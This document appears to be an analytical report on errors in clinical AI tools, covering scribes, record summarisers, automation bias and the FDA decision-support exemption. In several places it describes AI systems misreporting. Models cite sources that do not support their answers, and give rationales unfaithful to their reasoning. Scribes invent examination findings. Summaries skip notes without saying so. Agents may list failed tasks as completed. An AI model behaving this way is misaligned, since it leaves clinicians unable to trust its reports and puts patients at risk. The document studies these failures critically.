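Citations also need to be checked. *Generating Medical Errors*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes earlier tests in which models cited sources that did not support their answers. One model recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for an older type of defibrillator that sends current in one direction. The source it cited discussed only the newer type, which sends current both ways and uses less energy. A doctor who checked only that the source existed would have missed the problem.

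An error in the rationale doesn't always mean the answer is wrong. Barez and colleagues describe models that make a mistake in one step and later use the correct value without acknowledging the mistake. A dose calculation could likewise contain a wrong intermediate figure and end with the right dose. The doctor would have to redo the calculation to check whether the final dose was right.

Checking the stated facts cannot show that nothing else influenced the answer. This limits how much a readable rationale can help software qualify for the US exemption, which requires that a doctor be able to review the software's basis. A persuasive explanation may also discourage further checks. A doctor who suspects that the referral letter swayed the model can run a simple version of the hint test by entering the case again in a new conversation without the suggested diagnosis. Because answers also vary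 by chance, running each version a few times would be more informative than running it once.

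## Notes and record summaries that do not mark what was invented or left out

A doctor can check a model's rationale against the patient's chart, but AI now writes part of the chart too. If it records an examination that never happened, the next doctor to read the chart can't tell that it was invented.

### Twenty scribes in Ontario

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) describes how the province chose AI scribes for its doctors. Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, gave all bidders the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Each vendor submitted the notes its scribe produced, and medical professionals judged whether they were accurate and complete. Supply Ontario approved 20 vendors, all of which had submitted notes with errors.

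Nine of the 20 scribes fabricated content. Some notes included treatment steps that nobody had mentioned, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests. Evaluators also found notes that described the patient as anxious or stated "no masses found", although neither was in the recordings. An invented negative finding is particularly misleading because it implies that someone examined the patient. A doctor who reads it months later may see no need for an examination that never took place.

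Twelve of the approved scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen (85%) missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two consultations, and six (30%) did so in both. The audit's chart of error types uses the lower number. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), an account of a meeting at which the auditor general presented her findings, also uses it, giving 30% as the rate of incomplete notes. That figure leaves out the eleven scribes that missed mental health details in only one consultation.

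The two recordings show that errors were common across the products, but two are too few to reliably estimate how often any one scribe makes them.

### How the scribes were approved

Vendors first had to attest that they met mandatory requirements, including that their scribe produced comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario then scored them on other criteria out of 530 points, with a pass mark of 371. The accuracy of the notes was worth 20 points, or 4% of the total, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159. No criterion had a minimum score, so a vendor could have scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls and still passed with 437 points. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

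The evaluators never saw the scribes at work. Vendors generated the notes offline and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The Auditor General of Ontario warns that a vendor could have altered the notes or processed a recording several times, though the audit does not accuse any vendor of this. A vendor could have submitted the best of several notes without making a false statement about editing. If a scribe got the drug right only half the time, three independent attempts would produce at least one correct note about 88% of the time (1 − 0.5³). Submitting that note would make the scribe look more reliable than a doctor would find it.

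Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight. It agreed to set minimum thresholds, but in its response it gave only security and privacy as reasons. It also agreed to consider live demonstrations.

Another recommendation was for the software to make doctors confirm that they had reviewed each note. Doctors were already supposed to check the notes under the guidelines, but the scribes did not require a sign-off. Supply Ontario will work with vendors to find out whether requiring one is feasible. A sign-off would record that the doctor accepted the note, but it would not show which sentences needed checking.

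A later national programme tested its vendors more directly. The C.D. Howe Institute reports that the programme funds scribes for up to 10,000 primary care clinicians and that its advisory group took part in vendor testing and live demonstrations. By June 2026, doctors had used the scribes in more than 11.5 million patient encounters.

### The replies to the audit

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, responded that the hallucinations occurred while the province was testing products and that doctors make any final decisions on matters such as prescriptions (CP24, 2026). Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* quotes him as saying that this was "not actually in operational use with doctors". He also said that practitioners will always review the notes, according to the television station CHCH.

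The evaluators tested the products on simulated consultations, and Supply Ontario then approved those products for doctors to buy. The errors in the test are a reason to expect errors in use, unless the vendors fixed them first.

Studies elsewhere have found errors in real clinics. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians rated 494 notes that an AI scribe had drafted for them. On a five-point scale, they gave 86.6% of the notes one of the top two scores for accuracy and 82.5% one of the top two for thoroughness. They gave 23 notes, nearly 5%, one of the bottom two scores for accuracy. These results are much better than Ontario's, but clinicians could only mark down notes for errors they noticed.

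In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), consultant Will Falk objected that the evaluation covered "2024-era scribes" and that newer ones are better. He added that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. The objection about age is fair, and nobody should use the audit to estimate the error rate of a scribe on sale in late 2026. But rapid change also weakens the case for relying on a single approval test, because a vendor can replace the model behind its scribe after approval, and the new version may make different mistakes.

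The argument about review is harder to assess from the audit. A doctor who has just seen the patient is well placed to spot a wrong drug, but gets no help from a note that states everything with the same certainty. A missing detail is harder to spot than a wrong one because the doctor has to remember it.

### A summary based on a fraction of the notes

AI summaries of patient records are harder for doctors to check. Doctors use a summary because they haven't read the whole chart, so they often can't tell from memory whether it is right.

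An August 2026 study by Bodanki and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York examined Inpatient Insights, a summariser in use across seven hospitals. The tool is part of the electronic health record sold by Epic, a US software company. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the main results. The study covered 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters. On average, the tool used 5.8% of the notes available for a patient.

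The "twelve percent" in the headline is the share of small units of content, roughly one fact each, that an automated detector flagged as hallucinations. The researchers built the detector, which split 671 summaries into 40,452 units and flagged 11.79% of them. On average, that is about seven flagged units out of 60 per summary. A doctor who took the headline to mean that one summary in eight contained an error would greatly underestimate the problem.

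The detector makes mistakes too. On a validation set of 295 units, it agreed with physicians 96.95% of the time and disagreed on nine units. If all such disagreements were false alarms, the true rate would be nearer 9%, and if all were missed hallucinations, it would be nearer 15%. Even this range is uncertain because the validation set came from only five summaries. The rate also gives every unit equal weight, so a slightly wrong date counts as much as an invented diagnosis.

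Yesil Science calls the tool's use of so few notes "cherry-picking", which is too harsh if the tool was designed to report recent events. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes it as analysing "recent patient data" and highlighting important updates. Hospital notes also repeat each other a great deal, so skipping 94% of them doesn't necessarily mean missing 94% of the information. The tool could still miss a penicillin allergy that appears only in a note from an earlier stay.

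A summary that skips notes is a misreport if the doctor doesn't know which ones it skipped. In its description, Epic warns customers in general terms that the summary concentrates on recent data. For an individual patient, a doctor would need something more specific, such as a line stating that the summary used 14 of 241 notes, the oldest from Tuesday. Without that information, when a summary doesn't mention an allergy, the doctor can't tell whether the patient has none or the tool never read the note that recorded it.

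Some hospitals fill part of this gap through training. *From Notes to Knowledge*, a staff presentation from Akron Children's, explains that the outpatient version of Insights covers the past three years and gives references for its information. A doctor who remembers the three-year limit will know to look elsewhere for older events, but printing the dates on the summary itself would be safer.

The Mount Sinai study also compared 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries. Only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. Some of the differences could be harmless, since two good summaries may select different facts. But a doctor who generates one summary has no way of knowing that a second might have included something else. Testoni and Calixto found that disagreement among repeated answers to exam questions is one of the better warning signs of an error. Software could apply this idea to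 summaries by generating two and highlighting any statement that appears in only one.

In a survey of clinicians who used the tool, 97.8% found it easy to use and 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little verification. Summaries averaged seven flagged units each, so the second figure is at least as much a cause for concern as a sign of scepticism, which is how Yesil Science interprets it. The scale of use adds to the concern, because Epic reports that health professionals use its Insights feature, which includes more than the inpatient version, over 16 million times a month.

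### Links to the source

One remedy is to link each summary to the records behind it. Oracle, another supplier of health record software, includes a link in each summary that opens the sources used to generate it. According to Oracle's manual, this lets doctors confirm the information without searching the chart by hand.

Researchers at Stanford tested a tool with links of this kind in a hospital. Their pilot covered 384 discharges, and physicians used the AI's text in 57% of their final notes. The physicians also gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 25% of these were missing information, 20% had factual mistakes and 2% had made-up content. The physicians never reported a wrong citation.

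This pattern suggests that links make it easy to check the statements in a summary but don't help readers find omissions. A missing fact has no link, so readers can find it only by reading the chart, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

Most of the errors in the pilot appear to have been minor. The physicians judged that 88% of the summaries had no potential for harm, even before editing, and that none could cause severe harm. They rated one as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators then decided that it posed no risk, according to the trade publication TechTarget.

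### Counting and grading the errors

The Stanford pilot's 2% and the Mount Sinai study's 12% are both called hallucination rates, but they measure different things. The Stanford figure is the share of summaries in which a busy physician noticed and reported invented content. The Mount Sinai figure is the share of individual facts flagged by a program that checked all of them. A summary with seven false statements would count once under the Stanford method, or not at all if the physician missed them, and seven times under the Mount Sinai method.

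In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) set out a way to count and grade both kinds of error. They work at Tortus AI, a London company that makes an AI scribe. Doctors compared 450 AI-written notes with the consultation transcripts, sentence by sentence. A hallucination was a sentence in the note that the transcript did not support, and an omission was relevant information in the transcript that the note left out. The doctors graded an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

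| | Sentences checked | Errors | Rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 (44%) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 (17%) |

Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but omissions were so common that they accounted for over three times as many major errors. A vendor that reports only its hallucination rate would leave out most of the major errors in this sample.

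A hallucination rate per sentence can also make a scribe look safer than it seems to a doctor, who signs whole notes. The notes averaged about 29 sentences. If each sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, about 35% of notes would contain at least one (1 − 0.9853²⁹), even though more than 98% of sentences would have none. Real errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would lower the share of notes affected.

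Human notes also contain errors, and a fair judgment of a scribe has to allow for them. Asgari and colleagues report that changing the prompts and workflow reduced major errors below the rates earlier studies found in notes written by people. The company has a commercial interest in this result, and the comparison is between different studies rather than between a doctor and a scribe at the same consultation.

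Older models did worse when they summarised emergency visits. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on 100 visits and found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries and omissions in 47%. Only a third had no errors. Harm scores were low, averaging 0.57 on a scale up to 7, but three errors scored at least 4, the level for potential permanent harm.

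Knowing where the errors occur may be more useful to a doctor than knowing the overall rate. Hallucinations and inaccuracies were most common in the plan, the part of the summary that says what should happen next. Omissions were concentrated in the physical examination and the patient's account of the problem. Ontario's evaluators also found invented referrals and tests in treatment plans. A doctor with little time could start by checking the plan for additions and the history for gaps.

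Checking real notes by hand takes time, so studies of scribes in use often cover only a small sample. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024 and evaluated 356 of them (4.7%). They recorded accidental inclusions separately from hallucinations and rated how much harm each error could cause if left uncorrected. Such a sample is representative only if the physicians didn't choose notes by how good or bad they looked.

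### When the recording no longer exists

All these counts require comparing the note with a source, which for a scribe is the recording of the consultation or a reliable transcript of it. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology, when the auditor general saw her own doctor, her voice sounded different from usual, and she asked the doctor to look at the scribe's transcript afterwards. But such a transcript is also the output of an AI model and can contain inventions too.

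*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) examined transcripts from OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper and found that about 1% contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they added violence or false associations. These inventions were more common for speakers whose recordings contained longer silences, as happens with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

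The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that Nabla, whose medical scribe was built on Whisper, deleted the original audio for data safety reasons. A doctor who doubted a sentence in the transcript could therefore check it only against memory. A reviewer using the sentence-by-sentence method would also miss an invented phrase that the note repeated from the transcript, because the two would match.

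Recordings of medical consultations contain intimate details, and a leak could do serious harm, so there are good reasons to delete them. A vendor could reduce the conflict between protecting privacy and checking the note by keeping the audio until the doctor has signed. The doctor could then check the note against the recording before signing, though the recording would not be available if a question arose a year later.

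In March 2025, OpenAI released successors to Whisper with lower word error rates. A lower rate doesn't guarantee fewer invented sentences, because the measure counts every wrong word equally and most errors are small mishearings. The Ontario audit can't show whether invented sentences have become less common either, because a scribe that records the wrong drug may have misheard the name, or transcribed it correctly and then changed it when writing the note.

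### Agents that leave out what went wrong

Some newer AI systems are agents that carry out tasks in other software as well as writing text. A clinical agent might order a blood test, book a follow-up appointment and report to the doctor that both are done. If the blood test order failed and the report leaves this out, the patient could wait for a result that will never arrive. This error is more serious than a false sentence in a note about past events, because it gives the doctor a reason to stop thinking about the task.

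General-purpose models sometimes proceed when an input they need is missing. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, GPT-5.2 often answered anyway, especially when it had to follow a strict output format. That was not a clinical test, but a clinical agent whose report has a fixed field for completed tasks could similarly list a failed order as completed.

A summariser that can't open a scanned letter from another clinic may write a fluent summary of everything else without mentioning the letter, so the doctor will not know that it exists. Better instructions may make a model more likely to mention the problem, but the surrounding software can detect it without relying on the model, and can list any documents that failed to open at the top of the summary. If an agent reports that it has ordered a blood test, the software can check the hospital's ordering system and show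 the task as done only if the order is there.

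## Whether doctors catch what the tool does not flag

Most safeguards for clinical AI end with a clinician reviewing the output. Ontario's minister relied on that review when he defended the province's AI scribes, although the software did not require doctors to sign off. US law exempts some software from medical device rules if a doctor can review its reasoning. *From authoring to editing* (2026), a proposal for training young doctors to use scribes, points out that this safeguard works only if the reviewer is skilled at reviewing and the review takes place. Published studies of scribes in use mostly measure doctors' time and workload, so they provide little evidence of either.

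The main threat to doctors' review as a safeguard is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning.

### What doctors corrected in discharge papers

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial from October 2026 that recorded which errors doctors removed from AI drafts and which they left in the versions they signed. Researchers randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department into two groups. Staff assembled one group's discharge papers from standard templates, and an open model running on the hospital's own computers drafted the other group's. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

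The doctors removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added (82%) but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly (27%). These numbers are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. A doctor who has just seen a child will probably notice an extra claim about the visit. A wrong expansion is harder to notice because it replaces something that is in the chart. For example, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), and either looks normal in a list of past illnesses.

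Yesil's headline is harsher than the results, because reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records. This is reassuring, but only 58 records were AI-assisted, so the true rate of serious errors in such records could still be as high as about 5%.

The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. This doesn't prove that they reviewed the drafts carefully because, as Yesil rightly warns, edits don't show what the editor missed. To find out, a hospital would have to compare both the original drafts and the signed records with the charts.

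Editing can also remove useful material. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, summarises a Korean study in which six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases by hand and then edited AI drafts for the same cases. The edited notes scored higher than the handwritten ones for correctness (4.38 against 4.20 out of 5) and completeness (4.23 against 4.03). But the unedited drafts scored 4.34 for completeness, so the physicians had cut some details that the judges valued. The physicians had written up each case an hour before editing its draft, which may have made them better editors than they would be on a normal shift.

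### Deliberately wrong advice

Other researchers insert errors on purpose to measure how far a wrong answer pulls doctors away from a right one. The clearest estimate in *Augmentation or erosion?* comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious it looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

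| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The size of the effect may be different in a clinic. The researchers made up the suggestions and presented them as the output of a new AI product, and a real product that was wrong on 30% of cases would not stay in use for long. The bias could also be stronger in a clinic, where doctors may see a tool give hundreds of correct answers before it makes a serious mistake.

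*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose whether to look at the AI's advice. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Half were offered GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

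Physicians given the unaltered advice ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given the altered advice. This gap understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases had no inserted error. If that group also scored 90.5% on its three unaltered cases, it scored about 62% on the other three.

The trial shows only that 20 hours of training did not eliminate automation bias. In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (2026), the physician Sam Ashoo concludes that the training made no difference to the bias, but the trial can't show that because it had no untrained group. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice.

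Wrong advice had a similar effect in a study of autism diagnosis. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They also felt somewhat more confident when they used the software, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Their confidence did not follow the software's accuracy, so a doctor's confidence may be a poor guide to when the tool needs checking.

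### Persuasive reasons

An explanation can make an AI tool's wrong suggestion harder to reject. Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital studied this with ten readers and 100 chest imaging cases, and published the results in *Radiology* in August 2026. The study used two versions of AI support, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. GPT-5 received a radiologist's written description of each image and was right 76% of the time, while GPT-4o received the images themselves and was right 27% of the time.

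The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and a ratio above 1 means the odds rise with the factor in question.

| Factor | Outcome | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Better rationale | Reader rejects a correct suggestion | 0.79 |
| Better rationale | Reader accepts an incorrect suggestion | 1.71 |
| Greater reader expertise | Reader accepts an incorrect suggestion | 0.54 |
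| Greater reader confidence | Reader accepts an incorrect suggestion | 0.80 |

Suppose readers would normally accept 30% of incorrect suggestions. An odds ratio of 1.71 would raise that to about 42%, and the 0.54 for expertise would lower it to about 19%. A good rationale therefore helped readers when the model was right but harmed them when it was wrong.

The model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a soft-tissue cancer, for a 50-year-old woman with a lump in her chest wall. Its supporting description of the CT scan was detailed and scored four out of five for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the suggestion. The correct diagnosis was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. In another case, three of five readers initially missed a fungal infection in a man with diabetes, but all five got it right after reading the model's excellent rationale.

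Readers were also more likely to use the advice well when the model's confidence was high (odds ratio 3.82). This may partly be because good advice also came with high confidence. GPT-5's confidence was a better guide to errors than GPT-4o's on exam questions, and this study also gave the better model easier input. That may explain why the result seems to conflict with evidence that stated confidence is a poor guide to errors. The association was weaker among experts.

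Citations, like rationales, can make physicians more likely to accept a model's answer whether it is right or wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 34% of the time if it had no citation and 77% if it had one. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, a citation cut the share who kept their own answer from 92% to 35%.

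Citations were therefore associated with a gain of 43 percentage points when the model corrected a physician's mistake and a loss of 57 when it contradicted a right answer. If citations caused these changes, they would help overall only where the model corrects mistakes at least 1.3 times as often as it contradicts right answers (57 / 43). A strong model could easily meet that condition, but physicians would still be much less likely to resist its errors. The comparison does not isolate the effect of citations, because wrong answers that came with support may have been more plausible to begin with.

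Telling doctors to be sceptical may not be enough, because accepting a doubtful recommendation takes less effort than working out what is wrong with it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes chest X-ray research in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after being warned that the system was unreliable. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted the incorrect recommendations less on average than the correct ones but still accepted half of them.

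### How flags determine which notes a doctor checks

Doctors use a tool's own signals to choose what to check, so the quality of those signals affects how many errors they catch. The harder an answer is to verify, the more likely people are to defer to the software, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

Suppose a doctor has 100 AI-drafted notes to sign. Ten of them contain one error each, and she has time to check only 20 notes properly, so she checks the 20 that the software marks as uncertain. Those notes might contain eight of the ten errors if the flags are informative, but would contain only two on average if the flags are no better than chance.

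She may miss an error even in a note she checks. The doctors in the paediatric trial corrected 24 (about 55%) of the 44 errors of the two types described above. The table applies that rate to the example.

| Notes she checks | Errors in those notes | Errors she corrects | Errors left in the 100 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 notes with informative flags | 8 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| 20 notes with uninformative flags | 2 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
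| All 100 notes | 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

When the flags are informative, the doctor corrects four fifths as many errors as she would by checking every note, with a fifth of the work. The real advantage could be larger, since few people would check the hundredth note as carefully as the first.

Uninformative flags are no better than picking notes at random. They may be worse than no flags, because without them the doctor might have checked the patients with complicated medication, whose notes are more likely to contain mistakes. They also make the notes she skips look safer than they are. Two of the 80 unflagged notes contain an error (2.5%) if the flags are informative, but eight do (10%, the same rate as in the whole pile) if they are not.

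If the scribe marks nothing, she must either skim all the notes or rely on her memory of which consultations were complicated.

### Showing doctors the tool's uncertainty

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 scoping review, found only two studies that tested whether doctors do better when they can see a tool's level of certainty. In one, displaying the certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but their performance fell when the displayed certainty was high. In the other, explanations helped experts when the AI's certainty was low but did not help non-experts.

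The search missed some relevant work or used a definition that excluded it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2020 medical study by Tschandl and colleagues as evidence that AI support with confidence scores improves diagnostic accuracy more than support without them. It also cites research outside medicine in which explanations helped people when they showed where and why the AI might fail. An explanation of this kind could show a doctor a specific problem, such as a blurred part of a scan, rather than give reasons to accept the AI's answer.

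Hedged wording is less promising. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises research in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without improving accuracy. A tool that hedges every answer, like a model that reports 70% confidence on every question, is little help in finding errors.

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, found that examiners were less confident in the cases where wrong AI advice led them to change a decision incorrectly. The AI's own assessment was unstable in 45.8% of those cases. Displaying that instability might have encouraged the examiners to look again, but the study did not test such a display.

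Evidence on whether doctors learn a tool's limits from its mistakes is discouraging. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* cites an experiment in which the AI's observed accuracy influenced people more than its stated confidence. But *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) found that physicians struggled to learn from treatment outcomes that contradicted an AI's suggestions. The task was simpler than real care, with a yes-or-no treatment decision and no patient history. Doctors can also overreact to mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes cases in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw errors, even though the tool was performing as well as expected.

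### When doctors resist bad advice or gain from good advice

Some doctors are much harder to mislead. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a 2025 experiment in which dermatologists who were initially right kept their answer 85.6% of the time when the AI contradicted them. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer only 10% of the time.

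Wrong advice from the AI led the dermatologists to change 82 of 569 right answers to wrong ones, while right advice led them to correct 139 of 1,384 wrong answers. They gained slightly from the AI overall, but their caution left 1,245 mistakes that its advice could have fixed. Ignoring good advice was therefore a larger problem for this group than following bad advice.

Expertise probably explains part of their resistance. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found that misleading advice lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points in a professional dermatology task and by 17 in an art task for non-experts. The tasks differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of expertise. Song and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because their more expert readers accepted fewer incorrect suggestions about the same kinds of chest image.

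Beginners have less experience to draw on when an AI tool is wrong. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations reduced their diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

The case for AI support is stronger when experiments include the AI's right answers as well as its wrong ones. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 106 experiments, not all of them medical, in which people with AI outperformed people alone in 85% of studies. On average, though, people with AI did slightly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. An experiment built around wrong advice can't measure the benefit of right advice, so its results don't show that doctors would be better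 off without AI.

Using AI as a second reader to supplement the doctor's own reading may be one of the better designs. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports a 42.6-point gain among emergency specialists in subtle cases of collapsed lung. It also warns that junior doctors tend to gain most from correct alerts and suffer most from incorrect ones. Giving AI only to experienced staff would therefore protect junior doctors from incorrect alerts but also deny them the benefit of correct ones.

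Another design has the doctor describe the image before the AI suggests a diagnosis. Song and colleagues' GPT-5 version worked this way, and AuntMinnie credits the expert descriptions with raising accuracy from 27% to 76%. Some of that increase must be due to the change of model, since the other version used the older GPT-4o. Similarly, AuntMinnie reports that in a brain MRI study with 12 readers, the accuracy of the AI's suggestions depended closely on the quality of the reader's description. But a model that receives only the description can't point out a tumour the reader failed to mention.

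### Loss of skill

If expertise protects doctors from wrong advice, then a tool that erodes their expertise also makes them less able to catch its errors. The best-known evidence that AI can erode expertise is a 2025 observational study of colonoscopy in Poland. When working without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their centres began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards.

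The doctors may have become used to the software pointing out growths and searched less carefully without it. But the study compared different patients in different periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. Changes in workload or patients' risk could have caused some of the fall. The result also concerns a visual search, so we can't infer from it whether doctors who use AI scribes become worse at checking notes.

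Trainees, by contrast, could fail to develop a skill in the first place. Young doctors have traditionally learned to reason partly by writing their own notes, and *From authoring to editing* warns that studies of scribes don't measure whether that learning continues. A trainee who has only ever edited drafts may find it harder to notice what a draft leaves out.

### Who is accountable for a missed error

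In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, recommended holding physicians accountable for harm from AI they use. Its policy, as quoted by Ashoo, makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". The federation accepts that a physician may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but still expects the physician to interpret the output and justify the decision.

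There is a good case for this rule. Doctors already answer for decisions that rely on laboratory tests and clinical guidelines, and they can examine the patient, order another test or ignore the software. A harmed patient also needs an identifiable person to answer for the decision. If the software company became responsible whenever a doctor followed the software's advice, doctors would have less reason to check that advice.

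The argument against the rule is that it can require a check that people are unable to perform. Ashoo describes three steps in verifying an AI answer. The doctor must confirm that the sources contain what the model cites, judge whether the model interpreted them correctly, and decide whether the conclusion follows and suits the patient. The first step is fairly easy, but the last can mean repeating the whole analysis, which removes much of the reason for using AI. Reading the model's rationale does not replace these steps, because tests of faithfulness show that the rationale may not describe how the model reached its answer.

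The experiments support part of this objection. Doctors in the paediatric trial missed most of the wrong abbreviations, and physicians in Pakistan followed errors they had been trained to look for. The vendor or the hospital is also responsible for measuring whether the software's flags are informative, and the hospital usually decides how many notes a doctor has to sign in a day.

Accountability could instead depend on what each party was able to check. It is reasonable to hold a doctor responsible for signing a note that names a different drug from the one they just prescribed. It is much less reasonable to blame the doctor for missing an allergy in an old record that a summariser skipped without warning.

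## The US exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review

Whether the US government regulates a clinical AI tool also depends on what a doctor can check. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, which by law can include software for diagnosing or treating disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including administrative tools, electronic patient records, and clinical decision support that lets a health professional review the basis of its recommendations.

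Exempt software does not have to meet the FDA's requirements for medical devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that all device makers must register with the FDA, follow its quality rules and report adverse events. Makers of moderate-risk devices generally also need clearance before they can sell them. The developer initially decides whether its product qualifies for the exemption, but it can ask the FDA for a determination.

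### The four criteria

Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts decision support only if it meets all four criteria. The maker must intend the software:

1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from measuring equipment such as a heart monitor;
2. to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines;
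3. to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
4. to enable that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software for a decision about an individual patient.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The version from 6 January 2026 moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth. The current version, dated 29 January, only deleted a leftover reference to urgency. The guidance is not binding, so a vendor may meet the criteria in another way.

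The first two criteria depend on what goes into the software. A chest X-ray is an image, but a radiologist's written report on it is medical information. One blood glucose result is also medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern. Under the third criterion, software may list diagnoses or treatments and rank them, but it may not issue a single directive or replace the professional's judgment. Software that makes recommendations to patients fails this criterion.

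### What a vendor should disclose

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that vendors state the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients. It also recommends that they list the information the software needs, say how good that information has to be, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies. A doctor could then judge whether the study patients resemble their own, and whether the tool is untested or performs inconsistently in some groups.

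The FDA also recommends that the output for each patient point out missing, corrupted or unexpected data. This addresses one form of misreporting, in which software presents a gap in the data as a normal result. One of the FDA's examples of exempt software suggests treatments for kidney failure and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the patient's record.

The recommendations do much less to address overstated confidence. Study results show a doctor how often the tool was right, but the FDA does not ask for a measure of calibration, or for evidence that the tool's confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A vendor could therefore follow every recommendation and still sell a tool that reports 95% confidence in most of its errors.

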